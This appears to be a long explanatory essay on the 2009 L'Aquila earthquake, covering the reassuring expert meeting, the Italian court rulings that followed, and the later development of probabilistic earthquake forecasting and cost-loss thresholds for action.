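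Stati ended the meeting by thanking the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure the public. She then held a press conference with Cialente, Barberi and De Bernardinis. Blitz Quotidiano quoted Boschi as saying later that nobody could find a recording of it. Koketsu and Oki report that nobody there contradicted the claim that the area was safe. Late that evening Barberi and Dolce each telephoned Bertolaso to say that the meeting had gone "as instructed".

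Imperiale and Vanclay conclude from this that the meeting was a political stunt, while Koketsu and Oki think officials exploited the scientists. The wiretaps are strong evidence of what Bertolaso wanted but weaker evidence about the scientists, most of whom had no part in the calls and did say in the meeting that a large earthquake was possible. The scientists' mistake was to let officials who had come for reassurance decide what to tell the public.

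### Why small shocks do not make a fault safe

Small tremors release far too little energy to make a fault safe, though the energy theory sounds sensible because people imagine a fault as a pressure cooker, which becomes safer each time it lets out some steam. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so two units mean about 1,000 times as much. Koketsu and Oki calculate that it would take a million small earthquakes to release the energy of one of magnitude 6. Bertolaso's hundred tremors of magnitude 4 would together release less than 4% of the energy of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake. By 31 March, the real swarm had released at most about a thousandth of the energy of the earthquake that followed.

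The theory is also wrong about the direction of the effect. When a small piece of a fault slips, it shifts stress onto the surrounding rock and can set off further earthquakes. This is one reason earthquakes cluster, and why a seismologist who sees a swarm should raise the estimated chance of a large shock. De Bernardinis's reassurance was therefore false when he made it, and Boschi himself later criticized it as scientifically unfounded.

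### How likely a large earthquake was

After the disaster, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) calculated in *When are mitigation actions warranted* how the chance of a large earthquake had changed as the tremors became more frequent. According to Gulia's (2016) summary, the foreshocks significantly increased the daily probability, but it remained too low to justify an evacuation in their cost-benefit analysis.

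A rough calculation shows how both can be true. The long-run chance depends on which record one uses. Boschi told the meeting that strong earthquakes in the area recurred every two or three thousand years, which fits a single fault. But several faults surround L'Aquila, and strong earthquakes had hit the city in 1349, 1461 and 1703, or about once every 220 years. To estimate the chance after the shock of 30 March, one can start from the worldwide chance of a larger earthquake nearby within a week, which is about 5%. Most such earthquakes would be only slightly larger. Earthquakes of magnitude 6.3 or more are about 160 times rarer than those of magnitude 4.1 or more, so one divides the 5% by 160.

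| Basis of the estimate | Chance of magnitude 6.3 or more in one week |
|---|---|
| One strong earthquake every 2,500 years | 0.0008%, or 1 in 130,000 |
| One strong earthquake every 220 years | 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000 |
| The week after a magnitude 4.1 shock | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200 |

According to these figures, the shock of 30 March made a large earthquake between 4 and 40 times as likely as in an ordinary week, but there was still a 99.97% chance that none would come. The calculation leaves out the rest of the swarm, so the real increase was probably greater. Shore notes that many press reports put the probability of the earthquake below 0.001%. That is close to the lowest figure in the table, which does not account for the tremors.

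Some later models give a much higher probability because they account for the ratio of stronger to weaker shocks, which rose before the L'Aquila earthquake. In preliminary results from 2015, accounting for this rise multiplied the estimated chance of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake by a further 30 to 50. Applied to the 0.03% above, that would give roughly 1% to 1.5% for the week. But the researchers already knew how the swarm had ended, and no official had such a model in March 2009.

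An official could therefore have told residents on 31 March that a destructive earthquake was much more likely than usual but would very probably not happen that week, and that anyone in a weak building might want to be careful. This would have taken about as long to say on television as De Bernardinis's actual statement.

### The night of 6 April

A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April. It killed 309 people, injured about 1,600 and drove tens of thousands from their homes.

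Many families in the area customarily went outside after a strong shock and sometimes spent the rest of the night in a car or a square. At the trial, relatives and friends described how the victims had behaved during earlier tremors and after the meeting. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* explains that the court compared the two to see whether the experts' reassurance had changed what each person did. Some victims had given up their usual precautions after hearing that there was no danger. Two smaller shocks came in the hours before the earthquake, and according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, residents who might once have gone out stayed in. Koketsu and Oki add that a considerable number of the victims had moved out of weak buildings before 30 March and then gone back. One survivor told Nature (2011) that the official assurances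 were "anaesthetizing".

This testimony is the most direct evidence of reliance, but it has limits. The witnesses were grieving and gave evidence more than two years later, when the television interview was well known in the city. They also had to say what someone else would have done on a cold night if an official had spoken differently. Prosecutors thought they could show a link between the official reassurance and the death for only 37 of the 309 people who died. In one case the court found that the reassurance made no difference. An elderly woman who was too frail to spend the night outside used to sleep near her door instead, but her roof collapsed too quickly for her to have escaped.

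The other cause of the deaths was the buildings. Two days after the earthquake, Barberi told l'Unità (2009) that an American colleague had said the same shock would have killed nobody in California. He said that some of the collapsed houses had straw in their walls, and that the city's hospital, which was less than 20 years old, had also failed. Imperiale and Vanclay point out that specialists had known about the poor state of the area's buildings for at least 20 years, and that their interviewees knew of no civil protection plan for the city.

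The custom of going outside was also more valuable to people in weak buildings. A night in the car gave someone in a sound modern house little protection against a 1-in-3,000 risk. But it could be well worth the discomfort for a family in a cracked stone house that a strong shock would probably bring down, at least on nights when the ground had already shaken. Residents could have made that choice themselves. The Conversation quoted one of them as saying, "All we wanted was clearer information on risks."

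## The L'Aquila cases in the criminal and civil courts, 2010 to 2024

In 2010 prosecutors in L'Aquila opened a manslaughter investigation into seven men who had taken part in the meeting of 31 March 2009: De Bernardinis, Barberi, Boschi, Selvaggi, Calvi, Eva and Dolce. Alemanno and Lauta (2014) report in *The L'Aquila Seven* that more than 5,000 scientists signed a petition on their behalf, protesting that it was unreasonable to expect more of science. The trial began in September 2011, and three courts judged the seven over the next four years. All three accepted that official reassurance had led to deaths, but they disagreed about who was to blame for it.

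### The trial court, October 2012

On 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi, sitting without a jury, sentenced each of the seven to six years in prison, banned them from public office for life and ordered each to pay €450,000 in compensation. According to the text of the Tribunale di L'Aquila, they were charged with cooperating in negligent homicide and injury, so Billi treated their statements as a joint effort. His written reasons ran to 940 pages.

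Billi based the men's duty on a 1992 law that made the Major Risks Commission responsible for *previsione* and prevention. In Italian, *previsione* can mean prediction or forecast. The law defined it loosely as studying the causes of disasters and identifying the risks and the areas exposed to them. Prevention included informing the public. Billi concluded that the seven had to assess the risk carefully and give residents clear and complete information. Blitz Quotidiano quoted him as calling their assessment "approximate, generic and ineffective".

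Billi insisted that he was not punishing a failure to predict the earthquake, which he accepted nobody could have done, and Scotti found nothing in his reasons to suggest otherwise. But Billi thought the experts could have assessed the risk without predicting the event. One witness told the court that the earthquake was not exceptional for L'Aquila, given the city's history and the official hazard map of 2004. Billi added that if scientists cannot predict an earthquake, they cannot rule one out either. The experts' duty to assess the risk came with their official role, and he said they would have committed no crime by expressing the same opinions at a scientific conference.

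Scotti objects that nobody can predict the risk of an event without being able to predict the event. This is mistaken as science, because forecasts estimate the probability of events that nobody can predict, but the objection is stronger in criminal law. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, notes that the Italian criminal code holds people responsible for a harmful event they should have foreseen, whereas Billi asked whether the defendants should have foreseen the risk of one. Crispi also criticizes Billi for not appointing independent experts to say what a competent seismologist could have concluded in March 2009. Without that evidence, it was hard to show that the scientists had fallen below a professional standard, however thin their discussion was.

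Italy rewrote the definition of *previsione* in May 2012, during the trial. The definition now covers identifying "probable risk scenarios" and giving warnings where possible. Scotti thinks this wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction if it had been in force in 2009.

Billi also had to decide whether the reassurance had kept particular people indoors. Under a 2002 ruling of the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, a judge needs a general rule that links this kind of conduct to this kind of result. The rule can be a scientific law or a generalization from common experience. The judge then checks the rule against the facts of the case and rules out other explanations.

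To establish the general rule, prosecutors called a cultural anthropologist who relied on the theory of social representations, which holds that people in an uncertain situation form a shared picture of it from authoritative sources and then act on that picture. Billi accepted the theory as a scientific law, although he acknowledged that the probabilities it gave were low. He said that common experience would have led him to the same result. For each victim, he then compared the person's habits before and after the meeting and asked whether they knew what it had concluded. He excluded people who had stayed at home for unrelated reasons or would have died anyway, which left 29 deaths.

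The anthropological explanation was the weakest part of the evidence. Crispi reports the complaint that the expert based it on the testimony of relatives and friends, and that the court then used the same testimony to confirm it. The individual histories were better evidence and did not depend on his theory.

The defence argued that the victims were adults who had decided for themselves to stay indoors. Billi replied that their choice only looked free, because they had made it on false information. Crispi is right that this reply confuses whether a statement was false or careless with whether anyone relied on it, since a true statement can also keep someone indoors.

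### The appeal court, November 2014

Three judges, led by Fabrizia Francabandera, acquitted the six scientists on 10 November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Residents outside the court shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The judges published their 389-page explanation of the ruling in February 2015.

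The judges rejected Billi's account of the duty. The 1992 law listed tasks but did not say how to carry them out, so nobody could identify the rule that a scientist had broken. The judges also found that the gathering of 31 March did not legally count as a meeting of the commission, because only four members were present and ten were needed. The seven therefore no longer had to answer as a group, and the judges compared what each man had said with the seismology of the time.

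On that basis, the appeal judges found nothing incorrect or reassuring in the scientists' opinions. They also found that the scientists were not responsible for De Bernardinis's words, because informing the public was the job of the Civil Protection Department, not its advisers. Billi had blamed the scientists for failing to reject the energy theory when Barberi mentioned it. The appeal judges replied that the scientists could not be held responsible for something they had never discussed, as Cartlidge (2015) reports in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*. Barberi, the only scientist to give interviews after the meeting, had said in them that nobody could predict earthquakes, and no witness testified that his words had affected a victim's decision.

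The judges may have been too generous about what the scientists thought the meeting was for. According to Crispi, the judges found that the letter inviting the experts did not mention public communication. But Scotti, who worked from the trial judgment, says the agenda included advice on how to warn the population. If so, the scientists had good reason to ask what the department was going to tell residents. Even then, they would not be responsible for an interview that De Bernardinis gave before the meeting.

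The judges were weaker on seismology, saying that there was no reason to think the swarm had raised the risk of a large earthquake, and that scientists had taken the idea of small earthquakes triggering larger ones seriously only since L'Aquila. Francesco Mulargia, who had tested the VAN predictions and now belonged to the Major Risks Commission, told Cartlidge that this was "scientifically false". He said a swarm leads to nothing 99 times out of 100 but is still an important warning sign. The judges were also wrong about the history, since Kagan had explained in 1997 how seismologists could use clustering to estimate the rate of future earthquakes. The judges also had other grounds for the acquittals. Boschi, Eva and Barberi had all declined to rule out a strong earthquake, and prosecutors had not established what a competent colleague would have said instead.

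De Bernardinis was in a different position because he was a senior civil protection official and had chosen to speak in public. The judges thought he had been careless in giving a scientific opinion about the swarm when he was not a seismologist and had not waited for the experts to confirm it. They also thought he had been careless in telling frightened people, without any basis, that there was no danger. In their view, he should have listened to the experts first and then published their opinion. They held that he could have foreseen that residents would take his view for the commission's and give up their usual precautions.

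Crispi argues that this shows only that De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people would be reassured, not that they would die. The judges found the deaths foreseeable because nobody could rule out a strong earthquake, and Crispi objects that an event is not foreseeable just because nobody can rule it out. He is right as a general principle, since nobody can rule out a meteorite either. But De Bernardinis was in L'Aquila because months of tremors had frightened people, and the precautions they gave up were meant only to protect them from collapsing buildings. The kind of harm was therefore easy to foresee, even though the harm was unlikely.

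The judges also replaced the anthropological theory, which they thought lacked scientific validation. They doubted that any scientific law could predict how people influence one another's decisions. Instead they used a generalization from experience: people usually give weight to a public statement about danger when it comes from an authority that appears to have scientific support. They then looked for evidence that each victim:

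- had always gone outside at the first tremors;
- had come into direct contact with De Bernardinis's words;
- had found them reassuring, and had stopped going outside because of them.

This test was narrower than Billi's, which required only that a victim knew what the meeting had concluded. The judges found enough evidence of the link in 13 of the deaths. They acquitted De Bernardinis of causing the other 16 because they did not think prosecutors had proved the link beyond reasonable doubt.

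De Bernardinis's words may have had more influence on the night of the earthquake because he at first seemed to be right. He had said he did not expect the tremors to get stronger. The two shocks before the earthquake, at 22:48 and 00:39, were no stronger than the one on 30 March, and prosecutors argued that this persuaded people he had been right.

### The Court of Cassation, November 2015

On 20 November 2015 the Court of Cassation rejected the appeals of the prosecutor and the victims' families against the six acquittals, according to INGV, the geophysics institute that Boschi had once led. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today reported in *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). His two-year sentence was suspended, so he did not go to prison.

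The court gave its reasons in March 2016. Cavallo (2016), in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, quotes a passage in which the judges accused the trial court of trying to put scientific inquiry in a straitjacket. The judges held that scientists must be free to explore ideas and that their responsibility to society begins when their work becomes public. They expected more of a civil protection body that informs people about danger, which must give transparent and scientifically correct information in language that people can understand and cannot mistake. The state shared De Bernardinis's civil liability because it had failed to supervise him.

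This rule protects honest discussion among experts, but it also protects an expert who suspects that officials will use the discussion to reassure the public and says nothing.

The defence argued that influence over someone's mind should count as a cause only in crimes of intent or incitement. The court disagreed, saying that people behave regularly enough for a judge to start from what most people do in a given situation, as long as the judge then tests this against what the particular person did. A conviction required evidence that a statement had actually misled someone.

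Cavallo thinks this reasoning should not support any conviction, because an argument that relies on a probability below 100% cannot produce certainty. But proof beyond reasonable doubt requires a good deal less than certainty. If certainty were required, hardly anyone could be convicted of anything, because witnesses and laboratories can be mistaken.

In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), a discussion of the ruling, the criminal lawyer Domenico Notaro raises a more practical worry about how officials will respond to it. In its 2010 ruling on the deadly 1998 mudslides at Sarno, in southern Italy, the same court had expected officials to plan for the most destructive outcome they could imagine. Notaro welcomes the court's acceptance in the L'Aquila case that there are limits to what officials must foresee. But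 he points out that the court still bases the duty of care on the mere possibility of harm, and he fears that in a field as uncertain as seismology this will push officials to take precautions against everything. He also doubts that criminal law is suited to disasters that grow out of poor organization, where many people each contribute a little.

Bertolaso had chosen the public message before the experts met, but a court acquitted him on 30 September 2016, finding no crime in his telephone call to Stati (AGI, 2016). After his own acquittal, Boschi had complained that officials had used the scientists, and said that he would not have reassured people (Caporale, 2014, *Noi scienziati siamo stati usati io la gente non l'avrei rassicurata*). The only person convicted in the end was the one who had spoken on television. No resident had heard Bertolaso's call. When guilt depends on what victims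 heard, a spokesman is much easier to convict than the superior who chose the message.

### The civil suits

The families of seven students who died in several collapsed buildings also sued for compensation from the prime minister's office, which is responsible for the Civil Protection Department. A court in L'Aquila rejected the claim in 2022, and the appeal court confirmed its decision in 2024. The judges attributed the deaths to the students' own "incautious conduct" in staying indoors. They found no certain evidence that official reassurances had affected what the students did, and ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*. A further appeal to the Court of Cassation was likely, according to the newspaper.

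This does not contradict De Bernardinis's conviction, because reliance has to be shown separately for each person. But the phrase "no certain evidence" is odd in a civil case, where "more likely than not" is normally enough. If the judges did demand certainty, they held the families to too high a standard of proof.

Reliance was also unusually hard to prove for the students. *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti*, published in L'Indipendente, notes that they had come to L'Aquila from elsewhere to study. Many residents had learned from their parents to leave the house after a strong shock, so a relative could testify that someone had stopped doing it. A student who had arrived recently might never have had the habit, in which case no one could describe a change in behaviour. The reassurance could still have influenced such a student by removing a reason to adopt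 the local custom, but this is very hard to prove about someone who has died.

A separate civil ruling in October 2022 concerned a building in via Campo di Fossa, where 24 people died. The court decided that the victims were 30% to blame for their own deaths because they had not gone outside when the shocks began that night. Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose 25-year-old daughter Ilaria Rambaldi died there, rejected this. She told reporters that the young people in the building had gone to bed at two in the morning because they had heard that more small tremors meant more energy released (VelvetMag, 2022).

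| Ruling | Deaths considered | Finding about why the victims were indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial, 2012 | 29 | The seven men's reassurance kept them there |
| Criminal appeal, 2014, upheld in 2015 | The same 29 | De Bernardinis's words kept 13 there; no proof for the other 16 |
| Civil suit over seven students, 2022 and 2024 | 7 | Their own choice; no proof that they relied on the reassurance |
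| Civil suit over via Campo di Fossa, 2022 | 24 | Staying was partly their own fault, and they bore 30% of the blame |

The 30% ruling is difficult to defend if Piccinini's account is correct. The court blamed people for behaving as if there were no danger after a senior official had said on television that there was none. It would be fairer to ask first what each victim had heard, as the criminal appeal judges did.

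### Science, communication or risk assessment

Alemanno and Lauta write that the trial court held the seven responsible for what they knew and did not tell the public, and for what they should have known as leading experts. Lawyers who read the judgment generally disagreed with foreign newspapers, which compared the trial with the Inquisition's case against Galileo and concluded that Italy had put science on trial.

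The geophysicist Maria Brumm nevertheless made a good argument for the newspapers' view soon after the verdict, in *Why the L'Aquila Case is NOT about Risk Communication*. She pointed out that the danger was so small, even during the swarm, that sleeping at home was the reasonable choice. Perfect communication would therefore have led people to the same decision, and they would still have died. In her view, the scientists were convicted because that choice turned out badly, which amounts to punishing them for not predicting the earthquake. She admitted that De Bernardinis got the science wrong, but thought that even his mistakes pointed people towards a sensible decision.

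Brumm's argument works against evacuating the city or sleeping in a tent for months, but less well against the local custom of going outside for a few hours after a strong shock. If, for example, the chance of a destructive earthquake in those hours was 1 in 10,000, and the earthquake would kill one in ten people in a weak house, then going back to bed there carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Many people would accept that risk for a night's sleep, and others would rather sit in the car. Both choices are reasonable, so accurate information would probably have kept some people outside and sent others in, though nobody can say how many.

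David Ropeik, who writes about risk perception, thought the case was about communication. In Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict*, he noted that the indictment accused the seven of giving "inexact, incomplete and contradictory information". He argued that the scientists knew how frightened people were, yet left town and let an official who was not a seismologist describe their discussion. He also blamed the government for having nobody at the meeting whose job was to explain the results to the public.

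Ropeik assumed that De Bernardinis was summarizing the meeting, but De Bernardinis had spoken before it, so the scientists can be faulted only for not correcting his statement. Ropeik's view still fits the final judgments better than any other, because the courts in the end convicted only De Bernardinis, who had misinformed the public. Ropeik doubted that poor communication had caused the deaths directly enough to justify manslaughter convictions.

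Billi himself thought the experts had failed to assess the risk, and there is a strong case that this is what went wrong in the meeting. Nobody there estimated how much the swarm had raised the danger or discussed what a strong shock would do to the city's weakest houses. Selvaggi told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a map on which L'Aquila was in the highest hazard category. This was true and important, but the map described the danger over decades, and residents wanted to know about the danger that week.

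The case for convicting the scientists over their failure to assess the risk has a serious gap, though, because it is hard to show that the failure caused deaths. An excellent assessment on the evening of 31 March could have saved lives only if someone had then broadcast it, and De Bernardinis had already given his interview. Officials had also come to the meeting wanting reassurance, so prosecutors would have had to show that these officials would have passed on a more worrying assessment and that the victims would have acted on it. The appeal court was right to acquit the scientists, even though the meeting had served the city badly.

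Alemanno and Lauta welcomed the idea that professionals should answer for neglect in disasters, but warned that residents may stop relying on their own knowledge if the law treats experts as the only people who can judge a danger. In L'Aquila, the traditional rule of going outside after a strong shock was better advice than anything De Bernardinis said.

### Effects on later advice

Luciano Maiani, the physicist who chaired the Major Risks Commission, resigned the day after the 2012 verdict, saying that its members could no longer work calmly. Other senior members resigned with him. Seismologists abroad were also worried. Ian Main of the University of Edinburgh told Scientific American that the possibility of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion".

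An adviser who fears prosecution can stay silent or warn too readily. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake shook Garfagnana, a mountainous area of northern Tuscany, on 25 January 2013, the same month that Billi's reasons appeared. Six days later, the national geophysics institute told the Civil Protection Department that more shocks were possible. The department passed the message on, and local mayors urged people to leave their homes. Thousands spent the night in cars and public shelters, but no strong earthquake came.

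The timing suggests that the verdict made officials more cautious, but does not prove it. The Garfagnana earthquake was stronger than any of the tremors at L'Aquila before the meeting, so officials had more reason for concern. By the rough method used above for L'Aquila, a magnitude 4.8 shock implies about a 0.16% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more within a week, around five times the figure for 30 March 2009. But much of that week had passed by the time of the alarm, and the chance falls quickly after the first day.

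After October 2012, Italian officials had strong personal reasons to prefer a false alarm to a false reassurance. Six scientists faced prison over a reassurance, while residents who spent a night in their cars because of a false alarm could do little more than complain. The acquittals later reduced the pressure on scientists, but not on the officials who have to speak to the public. Like the message in L'Aquila, the one in Garfagnana failed to give the probability of a strong earthquake.

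## Official earthquake probabilities after L'Aquila, 2009 to 2026

### The commission's advice

In April 2009, Bertolaso appointed ten geoscientists from nine countries to advise Italy on earthquake forecasting, with the American seismologist Thomas Jordan as chair. They released their recommendations that October, three years before Billi's verdict, and their full report in 2011.

Jordan and colleagues surveyed six countries with frequent earthquakes and found that none had fully set up operational earthquake forecasting, which is the regular public release of short-term earthquake probabilities by an official body. They wanted Italy to publish probabilities all the time, even when the danger was low, so that people would get used to seeing them rise and fall. They also wanted officials to decide in advance what they would do if the probability passed a given level. An official who has to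 invent a policy during an earthquake swarm, under pressure from reporters, may choose whatever will calm people.

The commission also wanted to separate scientific advice from the decision to act, with scientists estimating the probabilities and civil authorities deciding how to protect the public. These roles had been mixed in L'Aquila, where Bertolaso had settled on a scientific conclusion before the experts met and De Bernardinis gave a seismological opinion on television.

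The commission proposed an independent panel of experts that would report directly to the head of the Civil Protection Department, who in 2009 was Bertolaso. Such a panel alone would not have solved the problem in L'Aquila, because a department head who receives honest advice in private can still tell the public something different. The panel protects residents only if someone also publishes the probabilities.

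### Building a forecast from clustering

Most short-term forecasts rely on the tendency of earthquakes to cluster. The standard method is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which some earthquakes arise independently and every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more.

A forecaster starts with the background rate, meaning the rate of earthquakes that no earlier earthquake triggered. The forecaster then adds a contribution from every past earthquake. Larger earthquakes contribute more, and each contribution shrinks with time and distance. In one common form, the model is:

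λ(t, x) = μ(x) + Σ K · 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) · (t − tᵢ + c)^(−p) · f(x − xᵢ)

- λ(t, x) is the expected number of earthquakes per day and per square kilometre at time t and place x, counting only those of magnitude M₀ or more.
- μ(x) is the background rate at that place.
- Σ means that the forecaster adds up the terms for all earlier earthquakes, where earthquake i had magnitude Mᵢ and struck at time tᵢ and place xᵢ.
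- K sets how many earthquakes a shock of magnitude M₀ triggers, and α sets how quickly that number grows with magnitude.
- c and p describe how the effect fades. Usually c is a small fraction of a day and p is close to 1, so the effect is roughly ten times weaker after ten days than after one.
- f spreads the triggered earthquakes over the surrounding area, with fewer at greater distances.

The formula gives a rate at one moment, so the forecaster adds it up over the region and the forecast period to get an expected number of events, N. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N), which is close to N when N is small. Shocks during the forecast period can also trigger others, so *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) simulates 100 possible continuations of the recorded earthquakes.

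Suppose a district normally has 0.02 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a day. A magnitude 5 shock strikes, and a day later it is adding two such earthquakes a day. Ten days after the first shock, a magnitude 4 shock strikes, which adds a tenth as many over the same time after it strikes. Earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are about 1,000 times rarer than those of magnitude 3 or more, so dividing the total daily rate by 1,000 gives the daily chance of one.

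| Time | Expected earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more per day | Daily chance of magnitude 6 or more | Multiple of the background chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first shock | 0.02 | 0.002% | 1 |
| 1 day after the magnitude 5 | 0.02 + 2.00 = 2.02 | 0.2% | 101 |
| 10 days after the magnitude 5 | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 | 0.02% | 11 |
| 11 days after it, and 1 day after the magnitude 4 | 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.04% | 20 |

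Most versions of the model treat an earthquake as a point and spread its effect equally in all directions, even if a major fault runs along one side. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) adds that ETAS does not track the changing state of a fault. Among faults with no recent shocks, the model therefore cannot distinguish one that is close to breaking from one that is not. The forecaster also needs suitable data to set K, α and the other constants. Zhong (2025), in *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru*, found that a reliable forecast required a record with at least one large earthquake and its aftershocks.

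### A large gain and a small chance

According to *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2010), short-term methods can sometimes give probabilities 100 to 1,000 times higher than long-term forecasts do. But the long-term probabilities are very small. Suppose a town's chance of a destructive earthquake in an ordinary week is 1 in 100,000, and a swarm raises it 100-fold, to 1 in 1,000. If officials raised an alarm every time the probability reached that level, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false.

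The forecast would still be valuable, because an alarm in such a week is 100 times as likely to be right as one in an ordinary week. Whether 999 false alarms are too many depends on how people respond to each one.

A gain is also hard to interpret without knowing the area it covers. When seismologists later ran ETAS for the day before the L'Aquila earthquake, they got a gain of 5 to 25 over about 3,600 square kilometres but about 100 over the 100 square kilometres around the swarm. A second method, based on how often past earthquakes had foreshocks, gave a probability 8 to 10 times higher than ETAS. Jordan and colleagues thought the uncertainty in both methods was so large that even this difference was only marginally significant. An official forecast should therefore give a range, which may have to be wide.

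### When a small chance justifies acting

The commission used a simple cost-loss rule to illustrate how to set a threshold. Suppose that protecting people costs C and avoids a loss of L if the earthquake comes. If the probability of the earthquake is P, not protecting them costs P × L on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when P is greater than C/L.

A cheap precaution can be worth taking even when nearly every alarm is false. If a precaution costs a household €10 and would avoid a loss of €50,000 in an earthquake, taking it 1,000 times costs €10,000. If each alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being followed by an earthquake, the household can expect 999 false alarms and one avoided loss of €50,000.

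Three examples in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Douglas and Azarbakht, 2020) come from proposals by Gordon Woo, a catastrophe risk specialist, for the Emilia region of northern Italy. Destructive earthquakes had struck there in May 2012, and the danger was still high in June.

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided | Act if the probability exceeds |
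|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stocks from a petrochemical complex | €20,000 | €20 million | 0.1% |
| Restock civil protection supplies | €1,000 | €500,000 | 0.2% |
| Bring in more soldiers and firefighters | €5,000 | €1 million | 0.5% |

At the town's raised chance of 1 in 1,000, removing the petrochemicals would just break even and the other two actions would not be worth their cost. Douglas and Azarbakht applied the same rule across Europe, producing 96 maps under different assumptions. Actions that cost less than 1% of the loss they avoid were worthwhile in the more earthquake-prone parts of the Mediterranean. They were rarely worthwhile in northern Europe unless the probability rose enormously or the action was extremely cheap. For floods and hurricanes, by contrast, forecasters can often give a high probability, which can justify a costly evacuation.

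Van Stiphout and colleagues combined the changing chance of an earthquake with estimates of the damage and deaths it would cause, then compared the expected saving from evacuating L'Aquila with the cost. They concluded that evacuating the city was not justified and that evacuation in general is "rarely cost-effective". They recommended that future measures target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

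A simplified calculation shows how much the case for evacuation depends on the building. Suppose a society would spend €2 million to prevent one death, and a week away from home costs €500 per person. If a strong earthquake would kill one in ten people in a weak house, being away when it strikes avoids an expected loss of €200,000 per person. Evacuation is then worthwhile above a weekly probability of 0.25%. In a sound modern building, where the earthquake would kill one in 1,000, the threshold is 25%. The rough estimate of 0.03% for L'Aquila was below both thresholds. The probability of about 1% implied by some later models would have justified evacuating the weak houses but not the sound ones.

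In *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016) applied the method to an imagined magnitude 6.6 earthquake near another city. They found that evacuating the city centre would be justified if a foreshock of magnitude 5.5 or more came first.

The rule is hard to apply because people disagree about the value of a life or a medieval church. Jordan and colleagues also point out that an authority loses credibility when the public thinks it overreacted, and Douglas and Azarbakht leave out such indirect harms. Including them would raise the threshold for any action that the public notices. But the rule at least makes officials write down their assumptions before an emergency, when others can challenge them.

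### Testing forecasts on future earthquakes

A model that fits past earthquakes may fail on new ones, because its designers could adjust it until it fitted. In a prospective test, scientists submit their forecasts before the earthquakes happen. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, fixes the region, the earthquake catalogue and the scoring rules in advance. Independent testing centres score the forecasts, and the modellers cannot adjust anything once the experiment has started. Fixing the rules in advance prevents disputes over scoring like those in the VAN affair.

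The tests compare the number, locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes with the forecast. Earthquakes cluster, so a test that treats them as independent will reject good models too often. For example, if a model forecasts ten earthquakes in a year, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of 20 or more if they were independent, so the test would treat 20 as strong evidence against the model. But one large shock can easily trigger ten more. Testers also compare each model with a simple reference forecast, usually based on long-run rates, to see whether the extra complexity helps.

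Clustering models have done fairly well. On the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy's geophysics institute began issuing 24-hour aftershock forecasts as a scientific test, and later analysis showed they tracked the aftershocks reliably. Jordan and colleagues report that prospective tests in California supported gains of 10 to 100 for such models.

Forecasts based on regular earthquake cycles have done worse. As at Parkfield, scientists expected earthquakes at Tokai in Japan and in the Mudurnu Valley in Turkey because some time had passed since the last ones, but neither earthquake came within its predicted window. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck west of the Turkish site in 1999, outside that window.

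These tests are slow because the events are rare. In August 2009 the project began a prospective experiment in Italy, and scientists submitted eighteen forecasts covering five or ten years. Zechar, Marzocchi and Wiemer (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, checked these forecasts against past earthquakes while the experiment ran, and noted the trade-off between robust results and early ones.

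A long catalogue can also contain less evidence than it seems to. *Pooling ETAS triggering parameters across subduction margins* (2026) points out that the short-term advantage of ETAS is often concentrated around large sequences. If 250 of a year's 300 earthquakes are aftershocks of one large shock, forecasting them well is closer to passing one test than 250. Success with aftershocks is also weak evidence that a model can tell residents near a swarm what they care about, whether a larger earthquake is coming.

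To save time, some researchers imitate a prospective test with old data. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) describes one in which each forecast used only earthquakes up to the day before the forecast period began. This is much better than fitting a model to the whole record, but the researchers still knew about the later earthquakes when they chose their models.

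The risk is greater when a study tunes its method on the same earthquakes it uses as evidence. Rundle, Donnellan and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Catalog of California Earthquakes, with Aftershocks Included, Contain Information*, looked for signs of large earthquakes in the changing rate of small ones. In a random year since 1970, the region they studied had about a 10% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.75 or more. When small earthquakes became unusually rare, the proportion of correct alarms rose far above 10%. But the record contained only five earthquakes that large, and the researchers had chosen two of the method's settings to maximize its success on that record. They also found more danger in quiet periods, whereas ETAS forecasts more danger just after a burst of shocks. Both could be right, since Rundle and colleagues looked months or years ahead over a huge area, but only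 future earthquakes can show whether their pattern is real.

### Italy, the United States and New Zealand

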